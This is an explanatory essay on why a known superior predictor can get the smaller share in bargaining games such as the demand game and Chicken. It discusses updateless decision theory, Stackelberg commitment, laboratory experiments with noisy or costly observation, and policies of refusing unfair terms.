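# When the better predictor gets the worse deal: commitment, randomisation and feigned madness as remedies

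## How the better predictor can end up with the smaller share

Game theory studies decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. In most of these situations, a player gains by knowing the opponent's move before choosing, just as someone who sees the other hand at cards wins more often. But in some bargaining games, two players have to divide something and both lose if neither gives way. The player who foresees the other's move (the predictor) may then get less than the player whose move is foreseen (the predicted player), because the predictor adapts to whatever it foresees and the predicted player can count on that.

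### The demand game

The usual example is a demand game for $10. Each of two players writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player receives the dollar amount they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The puzzle comes from Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote on the discussion forum LessWrong as cousin_it. His *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) includes it in a list of open problems in decision theory as "the stupid winner paradox". He supposed that two superintelligences could agree to take $5 each rather than lose everything. But a human facing a superintelligence can just demand $9.

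Most later discussion starts from the retelling in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this version, the predictor can simulate the human completely. The human cannot simulate the predictor and has only a vague idea of how it works, but has heard that it predicts very well. The human reasons that the predictor will foresee a 9 and answer with a 1, so the human writes 9 and gets $9, while the predictor gets $1.

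Writing 9 is safe against a predictor that wants money, because the predictor's best response is to write 1. A best response is the move that pays a player most, given what the other does. Against a 6, for example, the best response is 4, since a smaller number leaves money unclaimed and a larger one forfeits all of it. Against a 9, the predictor gets one dollar by writing 1 and nothing by writing 0. Any higher number produces a crash, the outcome in which neither side gives way and both get nothing.

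If the human demands 10, the predictor earns nothing whatever it writes, so the human has no grounds for expecting it to write 0. The human gets the full $10 if it does, and both get nothing otherwise. If the predictor picked at random among its eleven numbers, with equal chances, a demand of 10 would earn the human about 91 cents on average. To prefer 10 to a safe $9, the human would have to put the chance of a 0 above nine in ten. The highest demand that still gives the predictor a reason to concede is therefore 9. The predictor keeps a dollar only because that is the smallest unit in the game; if the players could write cents, the human could demand $9.99.

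The rules favour neither player, since any two numbers that sum to exactly 10 are best responses to each other, whether 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or 1 and 9. Even an unequal split pays out the full $10. The predictor gets the smaller share because it can foresee the human's number and the human knows this. Once the human has written 9, foresight helps the predictor, which would otherwise have guessed 5, say, and taken the total over $10. But the human dared to write 9 only because they knew about that foresight. A predictor that kept its ability secret might well have met a human who wrote 5. A commenter on Gram_Stone's *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) makes the same qualification, saying that the "(known)" ability to predict can be a disadvantage.

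Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that more predictive power could harm the player who has it. They wrote that it is almost as if the human's inability to predict the opponent gives the human an "epistemic high ground" or a "first mover advantage".

### The same result in Chicken

Gram_Stone shrank the demand game to the numbers 0 to 3 and compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Commenters objected that the comparison does not fit, because a player who is certain that the other will insist on the larger share does best here by giving way. They pointed to Chicken instead. In Chicken two drivers head straight at each other, and each chooses to swerve or to go straight. With the predicted player's payoff first in each cell, the payoffs are these:

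| | Predictor swerves | Predictor goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted player swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Predicted player goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The commenter who raised the game's counterintuitive side wrote that "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses". If the predicted player intends to swerve, the predictor foresees it and goes straight, because 4 is better than 3, and the predicted player gets 2. If the predicted player intends to go straight, the predictor foresees it and swerves, because 2 is better than 0, and the predicted player gets 4. So the predicted player goes straight and gets 4, while the predictor gets 2.

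Chicken also illustrates commitment in the usual sense of giving up the freedom to choose otherwise later. A driver commits to going straight by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver. The human in the demand game could still write a different number up to the last second, but the predictor concedes because it foresees that the human won't do so.

The better predictor can get the smaller share even when its predictions are sometimes wrong. Gram_Stone showed this for the smaller demand game, where the predicted player gets 2 by insisting if the predictor foresees it and backs down, and a certain 1 by giving way. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, a player who insists averages 2*p*, so insisting is better whenever the predictor is right more than half the time. The same calculation works for Chicken if the predictor acts on its forecast as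 though it were certain. The predicted player then averages 4*p* by going straight. By swerving, it gets 2 when the forecast is right and 3 when it is wrong, an average of 3 − *p*. Going straight is therefore better once *p* exceeds 0.6. Against a predictor that is right four times in five, the predicted player averages 3.2 by going straight and 2.2 by swerving. When the player goes straight, the predictor averages 1.6, less than it would get with perfect foresight, because one round in five ends in a crash.

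### Why the game embarrassed updateless decision theory

The predictor in Soares and Fallenstein's retelling followed updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) as an account of what choosing well means. Under ordinary decision theories, an agent revises its beliefs based on what it observes, then chooses the best act. A UDT agent instead chooses the policy (the rule linking possible observations to acts) that looked best before any observation, and follows it whatever it then observes.

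Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the attraction of updateless reasoning with a case of blackmail. A blackmailer who can foresee an agent's behaviour has a virus that, once released, will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The blackmailer will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that waits until after the release to decide will pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless agent compares policies before any release. It sees that a policy of paying would cost it $100 million, so it adopts a policy of refusing, which costs it nothing because the blackmailer foresees the refusal and never releases the virus.

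Newcomb's problem was the other main example. A being called Omega puts $1,000 in a transparent box, and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it foresees that the agent will take the opaque box alone. Whatever is already in the boxes, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, yet agents who take both find the opaque box empty. UDT handles this with a second idea, that an agent's choice is the output of an algorithm, so anyone who forecasts the choice by working through the same algorithm must arrive at the same output. The agent should therefore treat the forecast as depending on its choice.

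The proof-based version of UDT turns this into a procedure. The agent has a description of its environment and of its own algorithm, and it ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it searches policy by policy for a formal proof that adopting the policy leads to that outcome, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds one. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proves that a closely related agent takes only the opaque box, because the agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.

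The updateless agent is the one being predicted in the blackmail case and in Newcomb's problem, but in the demand game it is the predictor. Its procedure looks first for a proof that writing some number earns $10, then for one that earns $9, $8 and so on down. Because the agent can simulate the human, it can prove that the human writes 9, so any number from 2 upwards earns nothing. The first proof it finds is that writing 1 earns $1. The agent never considers that the human might have asked for less from a different sort of opponent. The human chose 9 by trusting a general belief about strong predictors, not by running the agent's algorithm, so the agent treats the 9 in its proofs as a fixed feature of the environment.

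Vladimir Nesov, replying to cousin_it, saw no paradox in this. He argued that the problem stipulates a weak player who is a "$9 rock", and that losing to a rock is not surprising. If the human would write 9 against anybody, Nesov is right, because one dollar is then the most the predictor could get under any theory, and taking it is no mistake. Wei Dai replied in the same thread thirteen years later that the weak player reasons its way to 9 and so is not a rock. It expects the opponent to simulate it, treat the result as given and play the best response, and it concludes that it should demand 9. Gram_Stone similarly distinguishes a program that always insists on the larger share from a player who insists only when the opponent is likely enough to foresee it. Dai's argument is stronger, because the human's demand depends on beliefs about the opponent and would have been different against an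 opponent with a different reputation. Nesov's point holds only from the moment the predictor chooses its number, when the 9 is already fixed.

Dai thinks the predictor did worse because UDT was updateless about observations but not about logical facts. Once the agent had computed the human's number, it revised its view of what was possible and chose its best reply. The obvious remedy would be an agent that is also updateless about logical facts, but Dai adds that nobody yet knows how to build one without causing other problems. In the demand game, such an agent would hold a response policy, a rule fixed in advance that specifies what the predictor will do for each move it may foresee, such as "Write 5, whatever the human writes." Whether such a policy would help the predictor depends a good deal on whether the human knows about it.

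On the list of open problems, cousin_it placed the demand game next to a similar problem, "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor is Omega. Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem has far more computing power than Omega. Omega cannot simulate the agent, but it can reason that such a strong agent will work out Omega's decision by simulation, treat the contents of the boxes as settled, and take both. Omega therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent too weak to work out Omega's decision might have earned a million. According to cousin_it, the existing formal versions of UDT failed here because they had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". The agent cannot prove that taking one box leads Omega to predict one box, because it does not know that its search will use only a small part of its computing power. As in the demand game, the weaker party reasons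 correctly about how the stronger one will use its advantage, but here nobody gains what the agent loses.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

One commenter on Gram_Stone's post concluded that stupidity can be an advantage, citing as proof that a rock on the accelerator pedal beats any intelligent driver at Chicken. Another replied that a rock wants nothing and so cannot win anything. Even if a rock can win, the example is poor evidence of what causes the advantage, because a rock is both perfectly predictable and unable to predict anyone else. People who discuss these games often confuse these two properties, and sometimes also confuse them with being hard to predict, which is the opposite of the first. Changing one property at a time in the demand game separates their effects.

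If the predictor loses its foresight and nothing else changes, neither player can foresee what the other will write. Writing 9 then becomes a gamble for the human, because an opponent who writes 5, as many people would, leaves the human with nothing. The human is as ignorant as before, so that ignorance alone doesn't produce the gain. The 9 was safe because the predictor could foresee it, so the human's gain comes from being easy to predict.

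Now suppose the predictor has its foresight again, and the human can read its response policy before writing anything. If the policy is simply to make the best response, nothing changes, because the human sees that the predictor will answer a 9 with a 1, and writes 9. But if the predictor has adopted the policy of writing 5 whatever it foresees, a human who can read this does best by writing 5 as well, and the predictor's share rises from $1 to $5. A human who cannot read the policy still believes that strong predictors give way, and writes 9, so both get nothing. Inability to predict thus protects a player from being swayed by counter-threats, since a threat cannot influence someone who never learns of it, but a player who misses a real threat also ends up with nothing.

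One objection to this account, raised in another comment under Gram_Stone's post, is that the human also predicts perfectly, having correctly foreseen that the opponent would write 1. That is true, and it shows that the ignorance that helps the human is narrow. The human has to know that the opponent foresees moves and makes the best response to them, because somebody who knew nothing about the opponent would have no reason to risk a 9. But the human can't run through the opponent's reasoning in detail to find out whether it departs from this general pattern. Gram_Stone compares the human's knowledge to reasoning abstractly about how a program must behave, and the more detailed knowledge to running the program.

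Being hard to predict doesn't help the human here. Suppose the human tosses a coin and writes 9 on heads and 5 on tails. This is a mixed strategy, a random choice among moves with fixed probabilities. The predictor knows the probabilities but not the result of the toss. Writing 1 would guarantee it $1, while writing 5 would earn it $5 half the time, an average of $2.50, so it writes 5. The human then gets nothing on heads and $5 on tails, also an average of $2.50, when predictably writing 9 would have earned $9.

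In matching pennies, by contrast, the better predictor has the advantage. Each of two players shows one side of a coin. One player wins a dollar from the other if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. If the player who wants a match can foresee the other's choice, that player copies it and wins every round. The opponent can escape only by becoming hard to predict, and privately tossing a fair coin is enough to cut the average loss from a dollar a round to zero. The games differ in how a predictor's best response affects the other player. In matching pennies one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the best response to a foreseen move hurts the player who made it. In the demand game and in Chicken both players want to avoid the crash, so the predictor's best response to a firm demand is to concede.

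## The case that being predicted is only another way of moving first

Some people see no puzzle in the demand game. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* asks what is controversial about it, arguing that a believable commitment is powerful in any negotiation if the other side knows about it, and that there are easier ways to show this than inventing perfect predictors. In one example from the thread, a player writes a number, shows it to a second player and leaves the room. If the number is 9, the second player writes 1, which takes no skill at prediction.

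On this view, the predictor gets the smaller share because it moves second. If it could show its number first and leave the room, it would get the $9. The human in the original game may write their number later, but a predictor that has already worked out that number is in the same position as someone who has read it.

### The leader's advantage

Economists have studied that position since Heinrich von Stackelberg described it in 1934. In his model, two firms sell the same product. The leader decides how much to make, and the follower sees the leader's output before choosing its own. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that the model requires a commitment the leader cannot take back and a follower who sees it before moving.

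Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, cut the model down to two choices for each firm so that students could play it. With the leader's payoff first in each cell, the payoffs in Deutschmarks were these:

| | Follower makes a small amount | Follower makes the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes a large amount | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader makes the normal amount | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

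Whatever the follower does, the leader earns more from the normal amount than from the large one. If neither firm can see the other's choice, the leader therefore makes the normal amount. The follower does best to do the same, so the leader earns 3.20 and the follower 4.80. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, after an older model in which the firms choose at the same time. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader does better by making the large amount. The follower can then earn only 2.40 or 0.80, so it makes a small amount to earn 2.40, and the leader earns 4.80. Seeing the leader's choice has halved the follower's earnings, from 4.80 to 2.40.

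A perfect predictor meets both of the model's requirements. It knows the other player's move before choosing its own, and the predicted player cannot go back on the foreseen move because the forecast cannot be wrong. One commenter on Gram_Stone's post objected that writing a number is only a move, not a binding commitment. Another answered that working out one's best strategy in the presence of a perfect predictor is the equivalent of a commitment, rather than the move itself, since working out a strategy and committing to a move both narrow the options that the opponent thinks the player might take. This answer holds against a perfect predictor, because a human gains nothing from a last-second change of heart that the predictor has also foreseen.

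The view also accounts for the rock on the accelerator pedal. If a rock can win at Chicken, it wins because it cannot swerve and the other driver can see that. One commenter would replace the rock with a human driver who is panicking or has bad judgement or slow reactions, since a human has preferences and so can win in the ordinary sense. In all these cases stupidity helps only by fixing the move. The commenter who brought up the rock conceded that people who make themselves stupid to get this advantage face the same problems as people who try to commit in any other way. Huck and Müller credit the economist Thomas Schelling with identifying those problems in 1960, when he pointed out that a useful commitment has to be irreversible and that the rival has to learn of it reliably.

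### When foresight has a negative value

The political scientist Steven Brams applied the argument to godlike beings in a 1982 paper on omniscience and omnipotence and in his 1983 book *Superior Beings*. He calls a player omniscient if it can foresee the opponent's choice. In Chicken, this ability hurts the player who has it if the opponent knows about it. With the payoffs used here, the omniscient player gets 2, while two ordinary drivers might both swerve and get 3 each.

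Someone who makes a decision alone cannot lose by getting free information, because they can ignore it, but in a game they can lose, because an opponent who finds out what they know may act differently. Game theorists then say the information has negative value, which Kamien, Tauman and Zamir studied in 1990 and Bassan and co-authors in 2003. The follower who earns 2.40 instead of 4.80 in the market game is an example.

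Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, looked for the effect in a larger version of the demand game. At the University of Copenhagen, 254 participants played 15 rounds for 100 points a round, and the computer matched them at random each time. Player A always made a demand before player B did. In the main version, played by 72 of the participants, B first decided whether to see A's demand, and A learned what B had decided. B was therefore in the predictor's position but could give up foresight with the opponent's knowledge.

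More than 60 percent of the Bs chose to look in the first rounds, but fewer than 15 percent did by the end. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), a later analysis of the same experiment, estimated that the share of Bs who declined to look rose by 3.5 percentage points a round. Bs who declined earned 46.3 points on average, against 31.2 for those who looked. As demanded 63.3 on average when they knew that B would look, but exactly 50 in about nine cases out of ten when they knew that B would not.

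In another version, B made the same decision but A did not learn of it. Here 82 percent of the Bs looked, and they earned 33.7 points on average, compared with 21.4 for those who did not look. Bs who looked thus earned about 12 points more than those who did not, whereas they earned about 15 points less when A knew of the decision. Participants chose for themselves whether to look, so some of each gap may reflect differences between cautious and bold people, but that would hardly explain why the gap reverses.

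These results fit the deflationary account of why a predictor loses, but they are less encouraging for the predicted player. In theory, an A who knows that B will look should demand 99 or 100 points. Actual demands were far lower, and many Bs who saw a high one answered with a number that left both players with nothing. When B looked, 24 percent of encounters ended without agreement, compared with 7 percent when B openly declined to look. As a result, B earned much less when A knew that B would look, while A earned about the same on average, 45.9 points when B looked and 46.1 when B declined.

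### How good the forecast has to be

Unlike a number on a sheet of paper, which leaves no room for doubt, a forecast may be wrong. Against a predictor that acts on its forecast, going straight in Chicken beats swerving only if the forecast is right with a probability *p* above 0.6. The threshold rises if a crash is worse. If each driver lost 10 in a crash instead of getting 0, going straight would average 14*p* − 10, and the predictor would have to be right more than about 87 percent of the time. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in plain sight doesn't need the other driver to forecast correctly.

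The calculation also assumes that the predictor always acts on its forecast, but a predictor that knows its error rate has reason not to. Let *q* be the probability that the predictor, after making its forecast, gives to the other driver going straight. The predictor's expected payoff is 3 − *q* from swerving and 4 − 4*q* from going straight, so it should swerve only if *q* is above one third.

Suppose a predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever move the other driver makes, and that before making its forecast it put the chance of this driver going straight at 3 percent. A forecast of "straight" raises that chance only to about 22 percent, because when a driver so rarely goes straight, most forecasts of "straight" are mistakes. The predictor does better to ignore the forecast and go straight itself. If the driver also goes straight, counting on the predictor to foresee it and swerve,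 they crash.

More generally, a forecast of "straight" makes this kind of predictor swerve only if it already put the chance of "straight" above (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). That is about 5 percent for a predictor that is right nine times in ten, and half a percent for one that is right 99 times in a hundred. So a foreseen move works like a public one even if a good predictor thought it very unlikely beforehand, as long as it gave the move some small chance. A predictor that strongly expects the driver to go straight will swerve whatever it forecasts, and the driver gets 4 every time.

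### Bagwell's objection

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, considered a follower with no prior doubt and found that the leader's advantage disappears when the follower has a small chance of misreading the leader's move.

In the market game, suppose that the follower gets a report of the leader's output that is right 99 times in a hundred. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, and it is pure if neither player randomises. There is no pure equilibrium in which the leader makes the large amount. A follower who was certain of that output would treat any report of a normal output as an error and make a small amount regardless, so the leader would do better to make the normal amount and earn 6.40. The only pure equilibrium is the Cournot outcome, in which the follower ignores the reports. The result would be the same if only one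 report in a million were wrong.

The result carries over only in part to prediction. If it carried over fully, being predictable would be worth nothing in practice, because real predictors make mistakes. Bagwell's general theorem, as Huck and Müller state it, is that the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the game in which both players move at once, provided that the follower has a single best response to each move. The market game has one such equilibrium, which is the one the leader wants to escape. Chicken has two, and in one of them the predicted player goes straight and the predictor swerves. This is the outcome the predicted player wants, and no amount of noise removes it.

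When forecasts are noisy, the opposite equilibrium does become credible. The predicted player swerves, and the predictor goes straight whatever it forecasts. With perfect foresight that plan would not be credible, because a predictor that foresaw "straight" would swerve. With imperfect foresight, a predictor certain that the other driver will swerve can dismiss a forecast of "straight" as an error. The predicted player can still get 4 but can no longer be sure of it. Likewise, in the demand game, the 9-1 split remains an equilibrium when forecasts are slightly unreliable, and so do 5-5 and 1-9.

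Even the leader in the market game may keep its advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out randomised strategies. They showed that when the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome.

Huck and Müller work out this equilibrium for their own payoffs. If reports are wrong with probability *ε*, the leader makes the large amount with probability 1 − *ε* and the normal amount otherwise. The follower makes a small amount after every report of a large output. After a report of a normal output, it makes a small amount with probability (1 − 4*ε*)/(2 − 4*ε*). Because the leader sometimes makes the normal amount, the follower has a reason to heed the reports. A report of a normal output is as likely to be true as false, and at even odds the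 follower's two options both average 2.80. The leader averages 4.60 with a 10 percent error rate and 4.78 with a 1 percent error rate, compared with the 4.80 it would earn under perfect observation and 3.20 in the Cournot outcome.

The noisy game has a third equilibrium, which is also mixed and lies close to the Cournot outcome. Van Damme and Hurkens argued that we should expect rational players to settle on the equilibrium that favours the leader, but theorists disagreed, and an experiment was needed to find out what people actually do.

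### Noisy observation in the laboratory

Huck and Müller ran their experiment at Humboldt University in early 1998. They divided 120 economics students equally among three versions of the market game, in which the reports the follower received about the leader's choice were always right, wrong 1 percent of the time or wrong 10 percent of the time. Each student kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false report on the outside. The follower read the report, made a choice and then opened the envelope. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with the 10 percent error rate.

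| Error rate of the reports | Leaders choosing the large amount, first round | Leaders choosing the large amount, last round | Leader's preferred outcome, all rounds | Cournot outcome, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

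Beginners who faced a 10 percent error rate behaved somewhat as Bagwell's analysis would suggest. With practice, though, leaders moved away from the Cournot outcome because they learned that followers treated the report as fact and responded to it. In Bagwell's equilibrium, the follower ignores the report and makes the normal amount. In the noisy versions, followers who read that the leader had chosen a large output made the normal amount in only 16 of 212 cases.

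A 1 percent error rate produced more leadership than no error at all, which seems odd. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom. Students in the version without noise understood the game after two rounds, and some then tried the other option for variety. Only three of their 23 choices of the normal amount followed a bad experience with the large one.

The evidence against Bagwell's pure equilibrium is therefore fairly strong for experienced players, but the evidence for van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium is weaker. The leaders' choices in the last round were compatible with it, but by then the followers received so few reports of a normal output that their responses could hardly have contradicted it. The 2000 journal version, also called *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, claims only that the behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's result.

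A predictor that accepts its forecasts without question acts like these followers, and the predicted player can exploit it even if the forecasts contain errors. The market game was a hard test of this because, unlike in Chicken, the leader's preferred outcome is not an equilibrium when both players move at once.

### When looking costs something

Observation can also fail when the follower has to pay for it. A follower who is already sure of the leader's choice has no reason to pay to look, and a leader whose choice goes unobserved cannot influence the follower. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of looking leaves players in many standard games with the payoffs they would get if the leader's move were invisible. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, for instance if they choose better options more often than worse ones but don't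 always choose the best.

That weaker assumption seems closer to how people play. In *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Morgan and Várdy (2004) varied the price of seeing the leader's move. As Poulsen summarises their results, followers paid less often as the price rose, and leaders kept their advantage when the price was low. But play did not match the mixed equilibrium that theory offers for this case. As with noise, the leader's advantage was more robust than the pure equilibria suggest, and no equilibrium yet explains how people arrived at it.

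The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can observe. Morgan's *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* compares two kinds of rivalry. In a contest, the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader has made, and the leader's commitment loses all its value however low the price. In a tournament, the follower can pay to see how effective that effort was, and commitment keeps its full value if the price is low enough. A likely reason is that the follower can work out the leader's effort from the leader's incentives, whereas the effort's effectiveness depends partly on luck and is worth paying to learn.

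Commitment can keep its value in contests too if the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found a mixed equilibrium in which the leader earns more than in the standard contest with free and perfect observation. A predictor that has to spend resources to simulate its opponent faces the same kind of choice, so a player who wants to be predicted depends on the predictor choosing to spend them.

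### Beliefs about who can see whom

So far, what the follower actually sees of the leader has decided the outcome. *Rationalizability and Observability* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2018) argues that beliefs about what the follower sees can be enough to decide it.

Suppose that Ann and Bob play Chicken, and both know that neither can see the other's move. But Bob thinks Ann takes it to be common belief that he will see her move before choosing, so he expects her to go straight, and he swerves. If Ann believes that Bob thinks this way, she goes straight, even though she knows he cannot see her. If Bob believes that Ann believes this, he again swerves, and the argument repeats at every further level. Even if Ann and Bob agree through any number of levels that nobody sees anything, a doubt at some higher level will settle the game in Ann's favour.

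Penta and Zuazo-Garin's example is a version of Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which thing. The steps work in Chicken because going straight is Ann's best response to swerving and swerving is Bob's best response to going straight. The only doubt must be about whether Bob can see Ann's move. If Ann might also see Bob's, the same reasoning could favour Bob. A human facing a reputed predictor meets this condition, since everyone takes for granted that the human cannot see the predictor's move. On this account, a reputation for foresight hurts the predictor just as much when it is false.

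Few people reason through dozens of levels of belief, so Penta and Zuazo-Garin offer their theory only as an "as if" model of a pattern that experimenters had already noticed in Battle of the Sexes. When one player moves first and the other cannot see the move, they tend to reach the first player's favourite outcome. The economist David Kreps reported that this happened more than 70 percent of the time when he played the game casually with students at Stanford.

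Hammond (2007) explains the pattern more simply in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*. If the first player could speak before the second moved, they would say they had chosen their favourite and recommend that the second player go along. Both players can work out that this is the only message worth sending and believing, so they can act as though the first player had sent it.

Timing had much less influence in Poulsen's demand game. Some Bs secretly decided, before A made a demand, whether to look at it, and others decided afterwards. At first fewer of the early deciders looked, but from about the ninth round the two groups behaved alike, and the As' average demands were almost the same throughout, at 59.9 and 59.5 points. Poulsen points out that his players already had unequal roles, so they did not need timing to settle who should give way. The same is true of a human and a predictor. Moving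 first unseen may break a tie between equals, but there is little evidence that it does more.

### What is left for the predictor to do

An obvious complaint about the deflationary view is that calling the predictor a follower, as economists would, explains its loss but doesn't show it how to avoid losing. One commenter on Gram_Stone's post asked why the predictor doesn't turn itself into an agent that always writes 9.

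People who hold the view can answer that there may be no advice to give once the human's choice of 9 is fixed, much as Nesov said of losing to a "$9 rock". Gram_Stone likewise considers it rational to give way to an opponent that insists on the larger share against everybody. Another commenter denies that the predictor loses, because it ends the game with more than it had at the start. The commenter who wrote that God loses at Chicken concluded that God either doesn't play it or changes the payoffs. Somebody suggested that God might prefer to punish greedy opponents, and the reply was that a player who cares enough about punishment is no longer playing the same game.

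The answer is sound when nothing the predictor does can change the opponent's move. It applies much less to an opponent who is still deciding, as most of the As in Poulsen's experiment seem to have been, since their average demand fell from 63 points to 50 when they learned that B would not look. The Bs could improve their position by choosing not to look before A acted, and most of them discovered this within 15 rounds. A predictor could try the same thing, but it would have to convince the human that it had not made a forecast.

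## Committing in advance to refuse bad terms

The predictor can stop adapting to the human's number by declining to look at it. It could instead keep its foresight and give up its freedom to make the best response. On this view, the predictor should have fixed a response policy before the human wrote anything and then followed it, rather than waiting to see the number before deciding how to respond.

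### A policy for the demand game

Let *m* be the demand the predictor foresees. A simple policy is to write 10 − *m* if *m* is 5 or less, and otherwise to write a number that leaves both players with nothing. If *m* is 6 or more, writing 5 is enough, because the two numbers then sum to at least 11. The table gives the human's payoff first.

| Human writes | Predictor makes the best response | Predictor follows the policy |
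|---|---|---|
| 3 | Writes 7: $3, $7 | Writes 7: $3, $7 |
| 5 | Writes 5: $5, $5 | Writes 5: $5, $5 |
| 6 | Writes 4: $6, $4 | Writes 5: $0, $0 |
| 9 | Writes 1: $9, $1 | Writes 5: $0, $0 |

A human who knows the policy gets whatever they ask for up to $5 and nothing if they ask for more, so they write 5. The predictor also gets $5, instead of the $1 it earns by giving way to a human who writes 9.

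Refusing by writing 5 rather than, say, 10 helps if forecasts can be wrong. Suppose the human writes 5 and the predictor mistakenly foresees a 9. A predictor that refuses by writing 5 still completes the fair deal, which writing 10 would have destroyed. A human who writes 9 also gains nothing if the predictor mistakes it for a 5, because the predictor then writes 5 and the sum exceeds 10.

The arithmetic doesn't require the limit to be 5. A predictor that accepted only demands of 0 or 1 would get $9 from a human who knew this and cared only about money. The case for a limit in the middle is that equal terms are safer. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on bargaining between AI systems, hawkish demands should be uncommon because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

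### A threat joined to an assurance

The policy combines a threat to refuse high demands with an assurance that the predictor will accept fair ones. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that a threat without such an assurance influences nobody, because people who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to behave better. He takes a threat's deterrent value to be proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. If the predictor refuses every demand, this difference is zero and the threat deters nothing. The difference is largest when the predictor always refuses a 9 and always accepts a 5.

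Myerson adds that carrying out at least one side of such a strategy usually leaves the player worse off. In the demand game, this is true only of the threat. The predictor gives up a dollar by refusing a 9, but it loses nothing by meeting a 5, because 5 is already its best response.

In Chicken, the corresponding policy is to swerve if the predictor foresees a swerve (the assurance) and to go straight if it foresees the other driver going straight (the threat). Both go against the predictor's interest when the time comes. Keeping the assurance gives it 3 when it could have had 4, and carrying out the threat gives it 0 when it could have had 2. A predicted player who believes in the policy swerves, since swerving gives them 3 and going straight gives them 0, and the predictor gets 3 instead of 2. The threat would work even without the assurance, because a player who expects the predictor to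 go straight regardless still prefers 2 to 0. A selfish predictor that could make people believe either policy would therefore drop the assurance and get 4.

When bargaining lasts more than one round, a promise not to demand more later can be harder to believe than a threat to refuse bad terms. Myerson points out that if adversaries expect a concession only to bring further demands, they may reasonably decide to fight at once. He thinks weak countries have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, and powerful ones of their restraint. A predictor much more capable than its opponents is like the powerful country. People who settle for $5 today may suspect that it will let them have only $4 tomorrow.

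### Tying one's own hands

Once the predictor has foreseen a 9, refusing gains it nothing in that game. Philosophers found the same difficulty in nuclear deterrence. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* sets out the argument that retaliation does great harm for no useful purpose, since it comes only after deterrence has failed. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* describes a nation that is confident of deterring its rival only if it sincerely intends to retaliate, because leaks or espionage would probably expose a bluff. Yet the nation recognises that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. The predictor has only a dollar at stake, but it too has good reason to adopt a policy of refusing bad terms, even though the policy may require it to refuse when accepting would be better.

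One remedy is to change the incentives in advance so that refusing bad terms becomes the best response. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than walking away. A seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

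The predictor could make a similar bet that it will never accept a demand above 5. The forfeit has to be more than $4, because the predictor would earn $4 by accepting a demand of 6. With a forfeit of $5, it would lose $4 overall by accepting a demand of 9 and nothing by refusing.

In other examples from Schelling's essay, negotiators gain strength by using agents or audiences to make it hard or impossible for themselves to concede. A board of directors can authorise its agent to pay no more than $16,000 and then not meet again for several months. Union leaders can persuade their members that $2 an hour is within reach, so that the leaders would risk their own positions by accepting $1.60. National representatives can make public statements that stir up opinion against any concession.

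### Keeping to a policy without a device

The research group AI Impacts observes in a blog post that people commit themselves either by cutting off options in practice or by being too honourable to break their word. A predictor with no third party to bet with would need something like honour. Two theories of rational choice are attempts to explain why a rational agent might have it.

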